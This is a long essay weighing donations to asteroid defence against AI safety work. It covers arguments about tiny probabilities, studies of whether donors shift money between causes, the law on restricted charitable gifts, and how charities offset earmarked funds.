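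Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), defends the most direct way of avoiding fanaticism, which is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Reasonable people may set the threshold differently. This approach lets us ignore Pascal's mugger, but it makes the value of a gift depend on how donors divide it. Suppose the threshold is one in a quadrillion, and that a single gift of $360,000 to asteroid detection has a just large enough chance of making a difference to meet it. If 360 people give $1,000 each instead, each gift's chance falls far below the threshold, so none of them has a reason to give, although the telescopes receive the same amount.

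Petra Kosonen illustrates this problem with an example in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and each of many defence systems has only a tiny chance of stopping it, though together they would probably succeed. If each operator ignores tiny chances, nobody fires. Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities therefore need not defeat the case for protecting the far future, since people can consider what they would achieve together. But they must then decide who belongs to the group. This approach might not help much with the real asteroid search, because even all its donors together have only a one in 300 billion chance of preventing extinction. Kosonen has also argued that people who discount small probabilities can be led through a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off.

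Hayden Wilkinson takes the opposite side in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), and Thornley, in *Summary*, cites him alongside Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas for the view that rejecting fanaticism has implausible consequences. Greaves and MacAskill explain Beckstead and Thomas's argument. It starts with a certain benefit, such as saving a thousand lives, and repeatedly offers a gamble with a slightly lower chance of success and a much larger prize. If each step cuts the chance by 1 percent and multiplies the lives saved by ten, the chance falls below one in a trillion after 2,750 steps. Someone who accepts every step, and whose preferences are consistent, must prefer the last gamble to the certain thousand lives. To avoid this, they must at some step refuse a slightly lower chance of success, however large the prize.

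Beckstead and Thomas also found that such refusals can make a choice depend on things it cannot affect. Wilkinson similarly argues that whether an anti-fanatic should take a gamble today could depend on how well people's lives went in ancient Egypt. His own view avoids this, but it has the implications that made fanaticism look wrong. Under it, people should let the thousand die for an almost certainly useless gamble, and they have no principled reason to turn down a mugger who promises enough.

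Greaves and MacAskill tentatively side with expected value because they trust their intuitions about what a whole society should do more than their intuitions about very small numbers, though they list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case. The dispute matters less for donors who can fund any cause and act as a group, because they can choose AI work with a one in 100,000 chance of success over asteroid detection with a one in 300 billion chance. Donors who fund only asteroid detection don't have that option. If they ignore probabilities below some threshold, and that threshold is above one in 300 billion, preventing extinction gives them no reason to pay for the search, even if they count everyone's contributions together.

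Donors who distrust tiny probabilities may still have a reason to fund a telescope, because it can also find smaller asteroids. On Chevalier's figures, the chance of an impact causing a local disaster with mass casualties is roughly one in 200 per century. People routinely guard against risks of that size, and reducing this one would protect people alive today. If these donors want to fund asteroid work, they should therefore prefer a telescope that can find city-destroying asteroids to a search for the last few undiscovered giant asteroids, even though the giant ones pose the greater threat to humanity's survival.

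## Evidence on whether donors move money between causes

Yudkowsky offered no evidence that people who give to asteroid defence cannot be persuaded to fund AI safety instead. Economists and psychologists have studied whether donors to ordinary charities give less to other causes after giving to one, and whether they switch when they learn of a better option.

Whether a donor has a fixed giving budget and whether they can be persuaded to switch causes are separate questions. A donor who always gives exactly 10 percent of their income has to take any extra money for telescopes out of their other gifts, even if no argument would change their mind about AI. Another donor might switch after reading one good article, but pay for the telescopes by taking a cheaper holiday, which takes nothing from other charities. An adviser needs to know both, because if an asteroid donor would pay for a gift to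 AI safety out of their holiday budget, the adviser doesn't have to talk them out of funding the telescope.

Economic theory doesn't settle how much one gift displaces another. *Does One Contribution Come at the Expense of Another?* (Reinstein, 2009) compares several models of giving. If people give for the pleasure of giving, which economists call "warm glow", and get the same pleasure from every charity, an extra $100 for one charity means $100 less for the rest. If they care only about how much each cause receives in total, a small gift to a large charity hardly changes what the other causes need, so they have little reason to adjust their other gifts.

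### Changes in a household's giving

Reinstein used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a repeated survey of the same American families. In 2001, 2003 and 2005, interviewers asked how much each family had given in the previous year to religion, health, education, people in need, combined funds such as the United Way, and other causes. Reinstein had about 3,500 households after removing families whose membership had changed and those reporting implausible gifts.

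Generous families tend to give more to everything, which hides any shift of money between causes. Across households, gifts to health charities and gifts to people in need had a correlation of 0.19. Reinstein therefore compared each household with its own average and adjusted for changes in income and tax. The correlation then fell to −0.04, so in years when a family gave more than usual to one cause, it tended to give slightly less than usual to the other.

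The pattern depended on how much people gave. Reinstein defined large givers as people who declared more than $1,000 in donations on their 1998 tax returns.

| Gifts compared within the same household | All households | Small givers | Large givers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion and all other causes | −0.05 | 0.08 | −0.10 |
| People in need, and health plus education | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Health, and education plus people in need | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
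| Education, and health plus people in need | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

Reinstein suggests that small givers mostly respond to whichever appeal reaches them, while large givers have a more stable desire to do good, which one gift can partly satisfy. The published version, *Does One Charitable Contribution Come at the Expense of Another?* (Reinstein 2011), added the 2007 survey and also found the most displacement among larger donors.

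These correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.10 means changes in one kind of giving account for about 1 percent of the variation in the other. Reinstein argues that the true displacement is larger, because an unrecorded windfall would mask it by raising all of a family's gifts at once. But the study can't show how many cents other causes lose for each extra dollar. It also found that families who started giving to one cause started giving to another more often than chance would predict. Between surveys, 237 households began giving to both health charities and people in need, compared with the 192 expected by chance.

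Reinstein's conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing makes a family favour one cause and turn against another at the same time. A family that decided medical research was a poor use of money and gave to a food bank instead would violate that assumption. If some families did this, the negative correlation might partly reflect changes of mind, which would be more encouraging for an adviser than displacement.

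### Giving after disasters

Disasters allow a cleaner test, because they prompt people to give to one cause for reasons unrelated to the others. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017), in *Lift and Shift*, studied 107,559 British donors who gave through accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation. The records covered 4.5 million donations to more than 80,000 charities from June 2009 to July 2014. In that period the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money jointly for thirteen large aid charities, launched six national appeals.

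In the first five weeks after an appeal, donations to the committee and its members were 381 percent above their normal level. Donations to all other charities also rose, by about 10 percent, then fell to about 6 percent below normal over the next five weeks. Over the full twenty weeks, the committee and its members received about 71 percent more than usual, while other charities received 0.8 percent less, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Donors had mostly made their other gifts a few weeks earlier than usual.

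Scharf and colleagues calculated that if the whole increase had come from other charities, those charities would have lost 4.5 percent of their donations. The study's margin of error runs from a loss of about 4 percent to a gain of about 2.6 percent, which rules out full displacement, but other charities could still have lost half of what the aid charities gained.

Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, used American tax records from 2002 to 2017 and the paths of 327 deadly tornadoes. They compared giving in places in the same state as a tornado, but more than 20 miles from its path, with giving there in other years and with giving elsewhere. Each death was associated with about $2.2 million in additional donations. The deaths stand in for the wider damage, since each additional death was associated with about $18.5 million more in destroyed property.

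Charities within 20 miles of the tornado received about $740,000 more per death. Charities in the areas where the additional donors lived showed no significant loss, and in an earlier version of the paper Deryugina and Marx ruled out a loss equal to more than 16 percent of the new money. However, the tax records don't show which charities each person supported, so if a donor in Oklahoma helped tornado victims and cancelled a gift to a research institute in California, no local charity would show a loss. Total giving did increase, so the donors weren't merely dividing up a fixed sum, at least among households that claim tax deductions for their gifts, which account for about 84 percent of individual donations.

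### Why the studies disagree

Reinstein found signs that one gift displaces another, most clearly among large donors, while the disaster studies found no overall loss to other charities. The amount donors gave doesn't explain the difference, because the British account holders were large donors too. According to Scharf and colleagues, the account holders gave an average of £279 a month, compared with £33 for donors in a national survey, and just over half would have ranked in the top tenth of British donors.

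The results depend on how long researchers track donations. After five weeks the British appeals seemed to have helped other charities, and the offsetting fall appeared only in later weeks. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that after foreign disasters, donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 percent over six weeks while political donations fell by 18.8 percent. Some political donors may only have postponed their gifts. Reinstein's surveys covered whole years, so they would miss a gift delayed from March to May but would pick up slower changes in what a family supports.

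Two results suggest that displacement falls on particular causes, which an average across thousands of charities can hide. The British appeals had almost no effect on other charities as a whole, but health charities received about 5 percent less than usual over the twenty weeks. Reinstein similarly found that families gave less to health when they gave more to people in need.

Displacement is larger when people have to compare charities directly. Reinstein's undated draft review *Are charities in competition?* reports that in one of his laboratory experiments, extra giving to one charity reduced giving to others by about half that amount, with charities that had similar aims especially affected. In a Dutch field experiment it describes, an extra letter raised €1.81 for the charity that sent it. Another charity lost about €0.10 for each regular letter it sent that week, a loss the researchers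 couldn't distinguish from zero. Reinstein warns that laboratory participants may be acting as they think they should, and he doubts that most real gifts involve such deliberate comparison.

When an adviser presents asteroid defence and AI safety side by side, the donor's choice resembles the one in laboratory experiments, and a new gift to AI safety would probably come partly out of the money for asteroid defence. If the same donor instead heard an appeal for AI safety six months after giving to asteroid defence, the two gifts might not compete at all.

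### Whether evidence changes where people give

Displacement doesn't show that a donor cares which charity does more good. *The Effect of Effectiveness* (Karlan and Wood, 2014) describes Null's 2011 experiment, in which members of service clubs divided $100 among three charities. Someone who wanted only to do the most expected good would have given it all to the best charity, but most members gave to more than one.

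Karlan and Wood tested how evidence affects real gifts. Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that supports small loans and business training in poor countries, sent 34,673 letters to 21,643 past donors in June 2007 and October 2008. Some letters told an emotional story about one woman. Others kept part of that story and added a passage about scientific research on the charity's work. The 2008 version reported that women offered the programme in Peru had 16 percent higher profits.

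About 17 percent of the letters led to a gift, and the research made almost no difference on average. But each doubling of a donor's previous gift raised the effect of the research on the chance of giving by about 1.5 percentage points, so large donors became more likely to give and the smallest donors less likely. Karlan and Wood think that larger donors care more about results, while for smaller donors the statistics spoil the emotional appeal. They acknowledge other explanations, including that the larger donors may have been better educated, which they could check only with neighbourhood averages.

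The letters asked people to support a charity they already supported, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would switch. It does help an adviser judge one risk of asking donors to switch, which is that raising the subject could lose a gift. Karlan and Wood's margin of error allows for a drop of at most about 1.2 percentage points in the share of people who gave, or roughly 7 percent of the gifts. An adviser who tells donors that their favourite cause is a thousand times less effective than another should expect to lose more than that.

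Ratings can increase donations to charities that people know little about. Yoruk found that an extra star from Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities, increased donations to relatively unknown charities by 19.5 percent but had no effect on donations to well-known ones. The ratings were based mostly on finances and governance, so the donors weren't necessarily looking for the charity that did the most good.

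Berman and colleagues came closer to Yudkowsky's question in *Impediments to Effective Altruism* (2018). They gave participants information that made it easy to compare the effectiveness of different charities, but participants still often chose a less effective charity when it served a cause they preferred. Participants evidently understood the figures, because they relied on them much more when choosing a financial investment or distributing aid on behalf of an organisation. They seem to have regarded their own giving as a matter of taste, and so did not see better figures for another cause as a reason to switch.

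That finding supports Yudkowsky's description of what many donors do, but not the stronger claim that they cannot be persuaded, because some people in such experiments choose the more effective option. Even a small chance of persuading donors can justify asking them.

### Asking for part of the gift

An adviser can also ask donors to switch only part of a gift. Caviola and Greene tested this in *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching* (2023) by letting donors split a gift between a favourite charity and one that experts considered highly effective. Offering the split raised the amount going to effective charities by 76 percent. Matching funds that increased with the share given to the effective charity added a further 55 percent. Giving Multiplier, a donation website built on the idea, raised more than $1.5 million in its first 14 months.

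Splitting a donation works because many people want both to support a favourite cause and to do good efficiently, and choosing between two charities forces them to give up one aim. An asteroid enthusiast with $1,000 could give $900 to a telescope and $100 to AI safety. If AI safety does 1,000 times as much good per dollar, this split does about 100 times as much good as giving everything to the telescope. Persuading one donor in ten to split their gift this way does as much good as persuading one in a hundred to switch completely, and the request is less likely to offend.

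### Donors to existential-risk causes

None of these experiments offered anyone a choice between asteroid defence and AI safety. The closest evidence comes from surveys that ask people in the effective altruism movement which causes they favour. In the movement's 2019 survey, which Rethink Priorities analysed, about two in five respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining, and more than half of those had moved towards reducing existential risk and improving the long-term future. The respondents were reporting their opinions, not their donations, and their movement urges its members to reconsider their causes. They resemble the cause-neutral donor much more than the asteroid enthusiast, so the survey is a poor guide to how often an enthusiast would switch.

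The experiments with ordinary donors may understate how willing existential-risk donors are to switch causes. Someone who gives to asteroid defence to prevent human extinction could fund AI safety for the same reason. In this respect the change is smaller than moving from cancer research to malaria nets. But for a donor whose real interest is astronomy, the two causes have little in common, and Berman's results are probably the better guide. An adviser can tell these donors apart by asking why they give.

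It is harder to make the case for AI safety with the kind of evidence Karlan and Wood tested. Freedom from Hunger could cite a randomised trial that measured its effect on women's profits. No such trial supports estimates of how much a grant reduces the risk of extinction, and the larger donors who responded well to research about microfinance might not respond to these estimates in the same way.

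The donations in these studies were also much smaller than major gifts to existential-risk research. The median household in Reinstein's study gave $400 a year across all causes, and Karlan and Wood's typical donor had last given about $25. Someone who gives $1 million to asteroid research is more likely to have advisers, a personal history with the subject and time to study the alternatives. Both studies found that larger donors behave differently from smaller ones, but neither shows how people who give $1 million behave.

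## Restricted gifts inside one organisation

A donor who rejects every argument for AI safety may still give to an institute that works on both asteroids and AI. In the earlier example, a $50,000 gift restricted to asteroids left the institute with $50,000 more for AI safety, because the restriction covered only the gift itself. How much of a restricted gift reaches its purpose therefore depends on the charity's other money as well as on the law.

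### What a restriction binds

American states take most of their rules from NCCUSL's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2006), a model law written by state-appointed lawyers. According to Nonprofit Issues' *May donor change restrictions on charitable gift?*, every state except Pennsylvania has adopted it in some form. Under the model law, a restriction comes from a written record of the gift's terms, which can be the charity's own appeal. If the institute asks for money to find dangerous asteroids, it must spend what it receives on finding them, but it can still spend its unrestricted money as freely as before.

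A restriction can end in four ways:

- The donor agrees in writing to release or change it.
- A court changes how the charity manages or invests the fund, for example because the donor's instructions have become wasteful. Lawyers call this deviation.
- A court changes the purpose itself, because it has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. Lawyers call this cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible".
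- The charity changes the restriction on its own, on the same grounds, after giving the state's attorney general 60 days' notice. It can do this only with small, old funds. The model law suggests a limit of $25,000 and a wait of 20 years, while the New Hampshire General Court's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* sets the wait at 25.

The first of these matters most to an adviser. Suppose the enthusiast gives the institute $50,000 for asteroids and a year later comes to think that AI is the greater danger. If the institute has not spent the money, the enthusiast can release the restriction so that the institute can use it for AI safety. The institute has to agree to any new purpose, because the money now belongs to it. A release can't move the money to a different charity, so an enthusiast who had given to the asteroid-only charity could redirect only future gifts to AI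 safety.

If the donor is dead or unwilling, the institute needs a court. It can't ask the court to free all its asteroid money at once because the programme as a whole does little good. NCCUSL requires a separate review of each fund, even if the charity invests them together.

### When a trustee thinks the money would do more good elsewhere

In the 1980s a Californian foundation asked a court for permission to spend restricted money where needs were greater. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) describes how the attempt failed. A trustee who wanted to move an asteroid fund to AI safety would have to make a similar argument.

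Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left most of her estate to help the needy and serve other charitable purposes in Marin County, near San Francisco. Her oil shares were worth about $11.7 million for tax purposes, but Shell bought them for $253 million in 1979. The San Francisco Foundation, which had to give away the income, served five counties, and Marin was the second-wealthiest county in the United States.

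Like most community foundations, which pool gifts for the benefit of one area, the foundation had a "variance power" in its governing documents that let it change the purpose without going to court. Using the power required a unanimous vote of its distribution committee. In January 1984 four members voted to lift the Marin restriction, two voted against and one abstained, so the foundation petitioned a court for cy-près instead.

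The foundation argued that the trust had grown so large, and the needs of the other four counties were so much greater, that spending everything in Marin was impracticable and inefficient. It did not claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs. Early in the trial the judge excluded evidence about needs in other counties. The foundation gave up in July 1986, after nearly six months in court. Some other parties still wanted the change, so the judge had to decide, and in August he refused.

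Dale thinks the foundation's case was weak even before the ruling on evidence, which newspapers reported had ruined it. In Dale's view, existing law defined "impracticable" more narrowly than the foundation needed, and the foundation's real hope was to change the law on appeal. Nobody appealed, so no higher court decided whether greater needs elsewhere can justify changing a gift's purpose.

To argue that money would do more good outside Marin, the foundation's staff also had to testify that its own grants in Marin were inefficient. The local charities that had received those grants were furious and fought harder to remove the foundation as trustee. The trust paid the lawyers on all sides more than $12 million. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, the trust's money then went to a new foundation for Marin. An institute that used the same argument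 to lift the restriction on an asteroid fund would have to testify publicly that its own asteroid programme was inefficient.

The model law came twenty years later and added "wasteful" to the traditional grounds for cy-près. This probably doesn't help a trustee who merely prefers another cause. *Restricted Charitable Gifts*, a law review article, gives the example of an endowment that has grown until it produces far more income than its programme needs. It also mentions a fund whose purpose has become impossible because the disease it was meant to cure has since been cured. By analogy, a fund for finding giant asteroids might qualify once astronomers had found them all, but not while it still paid for useful searching, even if AI safety would do 1,000 times as much good. Since any new purpose must be consistent with the charitable purposes expressed in the gift, a court would be more likely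 to choose asteroid deflection than AI research.

### Failed appeals in England and Wales

English law also binds a charity to the purpose it named in an appeal. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, explains in its guidance *Charity fundraising appeals* (updated February 2026) what happens if the charity raises too little or can no longer carry out the purpose.

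Suppose the institute raises £80,000 for a telescope that costs £200,000, and the project collapses. Its trustees first check whether the appeal named a secondary purpose. If it did, they must use the money for that purpose and needn't contact anyone. If it didn't, donors can by default have their money back. The trustees must return gifts to anyone who asked for this when giving. They need the Commission's approval for their plan to contact the remaining donors, except those who gave £120 or less, put cash in a collection or bought a lottery ticket.

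The trustees can then choose a new charitable purpose for whatever is left. They must consider how similar it is to the old one and whether it would be suitable and effective in present circumstances. If the sum is more than £1,000, the Commission must authorise their choice. Trustees could therefore propose AI safety, but they would have to explain why they had not chosen other asteroid work.

The law firm Mills & Reeve, writing about an earlier version of these rules, explained that donors to an appeal that fails from the outset have a claim to refunds because the law can't presume that someone who gave for one purpose would have been willing to support charity more widely. Yudkowsky made much the same assumption about asteroid donors. Under the present rules, a donor can override this assumption by letting the charity keep the money for its other projects.

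A charity can avoid most of this procedure by stating in its appeal how else it may spend the money. The institute could tell donors that if the telescope project falls through, it will spend their gifts on its other work against existential risk. Anyone who gives on those terms has agreed in advance to this limited redirection. Under the Fundraising Regulator's *Code of Fundraising Practice 2025*, a UK charity must not claim that a donation will go to a restricted purpose if it may use the money for another.

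### Donor-advised funds

Many donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity called the sponsor. The donor receives any tax deduction immediately and recommends grants to other charities later. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, the sponsor has legal control of the money once the gift is made, and the donor keeps only "advisory privileges".

Someone with such an account can recommend an asteroid survey this year and an AI safety group the next, without asking a court to change anything. The money is therefore easier to redirect than a restricted gift, but the donor has less power to insist on any particular use. In the UK, too, the money belongs to the sponsor once donated, according to Birketts' *Donor advised funds under pressure*.

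American courts have not settled what legal rights advisory privileges give donors. Fox reports in *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* that a federal court in California dismissed a donor's suit against the fund in 2021 because the donor had no standing to sue. Greenleaf Trust (2026) reads the later appeal ruling as leaving open whether a donor could sue a sponsor for interfering with the privileges themselves.

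A case in Colorado may test this. Philip Peterson advises a fund his father set up at WaterStone, a Christian sponsor. The fund held more than $21 million in 2023. Peterson claims WaterStone cut off his access in March 2024 and refused grants he recommended, including $1 million for a missionary organisation his family had long supported. In November 2026 MinistryWatch's *Client Sues WaterStone, Claims He was Blocked From Family Account* reported that the judge had denied most of WaterStone's motion to dismiss. Peterson can now pursue most of his claims, but he has not yet won any.

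### How offsetting appears in the accounts

The word "offsetting" may suggest managers who set out to defeat a donor's wishes. In practice, it can happen through ordinary bookkeeping.

Under the American accounting standard quoted in PwC's *Donor-imposed restrictions*, a charity that has both restricted and unrestricted money available for an expense generally counts the restricted money as spent first. The main exception is an expense that another outside source, such as a government grant, specifically covers. Suppose a museum receives $10,000 for a new exhibition and spends $12,000 on it. The accounts show that the museum has met the restriction in full, whether or not it would have spent the $12,000 without the gift. If it would have, the gift has freed $10,000 for something else.

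The charity doesn't have to keep the donor's dollars separate. Under the standard quoted in PwC's *Presentation of assets*, restrictions generally apply to a charity's net assets and not to particular assets. The University of Pennsylvania's *Restricted and Unrestricted Gifts* goes further and tells staff to correct the accounts if a department used unrestricted money while suitable restricted money was available. These rules are meant to stop charities from leaving restricted gifts unspent, but they also mean that a charity that carries on exactly as planned will finish the year with more unrestricted money.

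Some fundraisers recommend raising restricted money for programmes a charity already intended to pay for. GiveWell's *Room for more funding and fungibility* quotes the consultant Michael Cervino's advice to charities: "Go ahead and raise that money. You're going to spend it there."

### When a restriction works

GiveWell concluded from the case of Smile Train, a cleft-surgery charity, that a restricted gift adds to a programme only if it is larger than the unrestricted money already there and the programme can use more money well. Smile Train seemed to fail the second condition because it had too few suitable doctors, so a donor could have given more than its entire unrestricted surgery budget without producing any more surgeons.

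GiveWell then examined the accounts of major international charities, mostly for 2008, and found that most had a sizeable sum of unrestricted money left after paying for fundraising and administration. The accounts did not show whether some individual programmes ran almost entirely on restricted money, in which case a restriction could still work. GiveWell advised donors to find an organisation whose priorities they already shared and give without restriction.

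To follow that advice, a donor must decide what counts as the organisation. GiveWell looked at who decides how the pool of money is spent. Gifts to the Stop Tuberculosis Partnership passed through the UN Foundation, but the foundation did not control the partnership's budget, so a donor could treat the partnership as a separate charity. A donor could not treat an aid charity's programme in one country this way if head office decides how much each country gets. An asteroid donor should therefore ask whether the institute's asteroid team raises and controls its own money. If it does, a gift to the team resembles a gift to an asteroid-only charity.

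Toby Ord guessed that half of charities respond to earmarking. He thought that some might leave their unrestricted money where it was and others might move only part of it. One commenter replied that the arts organisations he knew allocated money by their own priorities unless a restriction prevented this. Another thought charities had little reason to do what Ord described, since few publish their spending by programme and few donors ask for it.

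A third commenter, Stephen Weinstein, proposed a policy that would reverse offsetting. A charity would divide its unrestricted money between programmes in proportion to the restricted gifts each had received. If two programmes each have $200 in restricted gifts and the charity has $1,000 of unrestricted money, each programme gets a total of $700. If a donor then gives another $100 to the first programme, that programme has $300 of the $500 in restricted gifts and receives 60 percent of the unrestricted money, for a total of $900. The $100 gift adds $200 to the first programme and takes $100 from the second. The person who answered Weinstein had never seen a charity do this.

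### A model of partial offsetting

Grilo (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of restricted donations*, turned the disagreement into a formula. Let *T* be the charity's budget before the gift, *f* the share it spends on the programme the donor has chosen, and *u* the fraction of that programme's money that is unrestricted. The donor gives *D*. If the charity wants the programme to keep the same share of the enlarged budget, it must move (1 − *f*)*D* of unrestricted money out of the programme. Grilo allows for a weaker response by multiplying this by a number *a* between 0 and 1. The charity also can't move more unrestricted money than the programme has, which is *ufT*. The offset is therefore

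*F* = min(*a*(1 − *f*)*D*, *ufT*),

and the programme gains *D* − *F*.

A hypothetical institute spends $1 million of its $10 million budget on asteroids. Half of that $1 million is unrestricted, so the institute can move at most $500,000 to other work. It tries to keep each cause's share of the budget constant, so *a* is 1. If a donor gives $400,000 for asteroids, the institute moves $360,000 of unrestricted money, equal to 90 percent of the gift, to its other work, and asteroid work gains only $40,000. If the donor gives $2 million, the institute would like to move $1.8 million but can move only $500,000, so asteroid work gains $1.5 million.

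In GiveWell's case, managers offset the whole gift if they can, because they think the programme already has the right amount of money. The table compares the two views and also includes a charity that responds half as strongly as Grilo's formula allows.

| Restricted gift | Gain if the charity does not respond (*a* = 0) | Gain if it responds by half (*a* = 0.5) | Gain if it keeps shares constant (*a* = 1) | Gain if it offsets all it can |
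|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $0.22 million | $0.04 million | $0 |
| $1 million | $1 million | $0.55 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $2 million | $2 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

The disagreement about how charities behave matters greatly for the smallest gift and hardly at all for the largest. If the institute keeps its budget shares constant, each dollar adds ten cents to asteroid work until the gift reaches about $556,000. By then the institute has moved all the money it can out of asteroid work, so every further dollar adds a full dollar. The threshold applies to the total given in a year, regardless of order, so several enthusiasts who each give $400,000 would pass it together.

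Which response is more plausible depends on why the institute funds asteroid work. In the earlier example of diminishing returns, the best plan gave each cause a fixed share of the budget. Managers who see their programmes that way would behave as Grilo's formula predicts when *a* is 1. Managers who fund asteroid work only to complete one project of known cost would have no use for extra money there and would offset as much as they could.

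The formula covers a single budget, but an institute can often spread a gift over several. Suppose it spends the $2 million gift at $500,000 a year for four years, and its other income stays the same. Each year it can move $450,000 of unrestricted money out of asteroid work, which is within the limit. Asteroid work then gains $50,000 a year, or $200,000 in total, instead of $1.5 million. A donor who wants a large gift to exceed what the institute can offset therefore has reason to ask it to spend the money quickly, if the programme can use it well at that speed.

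Grilo also uses the offset to estimate how much good the gift does. If a dollar does *E*₁ units of good in the chosen programme and *E*₂ in the charity's other work, the average for the gift is

(1 − *F*/*D*)*E*₁ + (*F*/*D*)*E*₂.

Suppose the institute's other work is all AI safety and does 1,000 times as much good per dollar as its asteroid work. Each dollar of the $400,000 gift then does about 900 times as much good as a dollar spent on asteroids, and each dollar of the $2 million gift does about 250 times as much. If funds are fully fungible and the institute has enough money to move, the formula gives the same result as for an unrestricted gift, so a $400,000 gift restricted to AI safety would also add $360,000 to AI safety and $40,000 to asteroids.

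Advising asteroid enthusiasts to give to this institute instead of an asteroid-only charity would help AI safety only if the institute's managers valued asteroid work far more than an adviser who favours AI safety does. Managers who shared the adviser's view would have no unrestricted money in asteroid work to withdraw.

### How much charities offset

Nobody has published a good estimate of *a* for existential-risk charities. The figures charity evaluators use are mostly judgements. GiveWell has typically assumed that a charity with several programmes diverts 5 percent of a donation from the intended programme, and that a charity with one programme diverts nothing. Joshi, of the charity evaluator SoGive, challenged the figure of zero for the SCI Foundation, which treats people for parasitic worms. SCI had also begun work on water and sanitation, and in some years half or more of its income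 had been unrestricted.

Joshi thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1 percent to 100 percent and took the geometric mean, 10 percent. On the assumption that SCI's other work did no good, this lowered GiveWell's estimate of SCI's cost-effectiveness from 13.5 to 11.7 times that of giving people cash. Joshi acknowledged that, with such a wide range, the 10 percent is little more than a placeholder.

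More usefully, he points out that a charity may spend most of its money on one programme but put most of its new money into another. If the institute has decided to keep its asteroid budget at $1 million while AI safety grows, the asteroid programme's present share, *f*, is a poor guide to the effect of a new gift. The institute would offset the whole $400,000, as in GiveWell's case.

Economists have better data on foreign aid, because governments publish their budgets. Tarhan Feyzioglu, Vinaya Swaroop and Min Zhu reported in 1998 that governments which received cheap loans earmarked for agriculture, education or energy cut their own spending on those sectors. Loans for transport and communications did lead to additional spending on those sectors. In 2010 Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated that governments cut their own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14 for every dollar of health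 aid they received, depending on the data used. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid reanalysed the figures two years later and found that the effect did not hold up once they removed unreliable and extreme data points.

These studies make it hard to believe either that recipients never offset earmarked money or that they always offset all of it, but they can't be used to estimate *a* for the institute. A health ministry usually has a large budget of its own to withdraw, and aid may continue for decades, giving the ministry time to adjust. A small charity might have only one or two unrestricted salaries in its asteroid programme and be reluctant to dismiss anyone because of a single gift.

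### Promises not to offset

A charity can promise more than the law requires. Rethink Priorities, which researches several causes, has told donors that, under its current plans, restricted gifts for its animal welfare or AI work would not change how it allocates unrestricted money, although gifts for other areas might. If a donor is worried about this, it offers to raise the area's budget by the full amount of the gift, which amounts to setting *a* at zero. It also warns that a small gift restricted to one project may be impractical if the project needs much more money to go ahead.

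Such a promise is valuable but hard for an outsider to check, because only the charity knows what the budget would have been without the gift. A donor who is giving enough to negotiate can ask for the planned budget before mentioning a sum, and can make payment conditional on the programme's other funding. In the $400,000 example, the enthusiast could pay only if the institute still spends $1 million from other sources on asteroids that year. For later years, the donor would need another condition or would have to trust the institute.

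### What donors want from a restriction

Charities have a strong reason to obey the letter of a restriction. Washington State University's *You did what with my donation?* describes three studies in which people gave $1 to a particular project in rural India or Peru and then learned that the charity had spent it on something else. They felt betrayed, even though the money had gone to another good cause, and were less willing to give again. They were most upset when the charity moved money away from a basic need, for example from drinking water to a library. In a much larger dispute, the singer Garth Brooks won a lawsuit against an Oklahoma hospital that refused to return the $500,000 he believed would pay for a women's health centre named after his mother.

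In all these cases the charity spent the gift itself on another purpose. An institute that offsets a gift still spends it as the donor asked, so the studies can't show how donors would react to offsetting. Donors might feel just as cheated if they learned of it, but they seldom do, so a charity that fears their anger has much more reason to avoid open redirection than offsetting.

Many donors may not want much control over their gifts. In *A Field Experiment on Directed Giving at a Public University*, Eckel, Herberich and Meer asked potential donors to support the university's unrestricted annual fund. Some could also direct all or part of their gift to the college they had graduated from. This option did not make people more likely to give, but it led to significantly larger gifts, even though very few donors used it. Perhaps donors liked being asked, or took the offer as a sign that the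 university would respect their wishes.

If existential-risk donors behave similarly, the institute could raise more money by letting them choose between asteroids and AI safety, and most of the extra money would arrive unrestricted. But alumni choosing between their college and their university may care less about the difference than an asteroid enthusiast does. The few donors who tick the asteroid box would probably mind most if their gift paid for AI research. If the institute plans to offset those gifts, it should say so beside the box, even if some donors then give to an asteroid-only charity instead.

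## How other donors respond to a gift

A donor who favours asteroid work can give to an asteroid-only charity so that the managers of a mixed institute can't offset the gift, but a foundation that supports both causes still can. In a 2014 blog post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that it is harder to favour a particular cause when other donors pay attention to room for more funding.

Suppose a foundation thinks that 80 percent of private money for existential risk should go to AI safety and 20 percent to asteroid defence, and it sets its grants to achieve that split. A small donor then gives $1,000 to asteroid defence. The total is now $1,000 larger, so the foundation wants asteroid defence to have only $200 more than before, and it moves $800 of its own money to AI safety. If the donor had given the $1,000 to AI safety instead, the foundation would have moved $200 to asteroid defence.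 Either way, AI safety gains $800 and asteroid defence gains $200. As long as the foundation has enough money in each cause to withdraw, no small donor can change the proportions.

### When a charity's budget does not grow

Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, write the good done by each donated dollar as a product of three factors:

(change in good ÷ change in activity) × (change in activity ÷ change in budget) × (change in budget ÷ change in donation)

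Suppose one more night of observing at an asteroid survey does 50 units of good, and each extra $1,000 in the survey's budget pays for a tenth of a night. If a $1,000 gift raises the budget by $1,000, it does 50 × 0.1 × 1 = 5 units of good. If a foundation that also funds the survey responds by withdrawing $800, the budget rises by only $200, and the gift does 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 unit of good at the survey.

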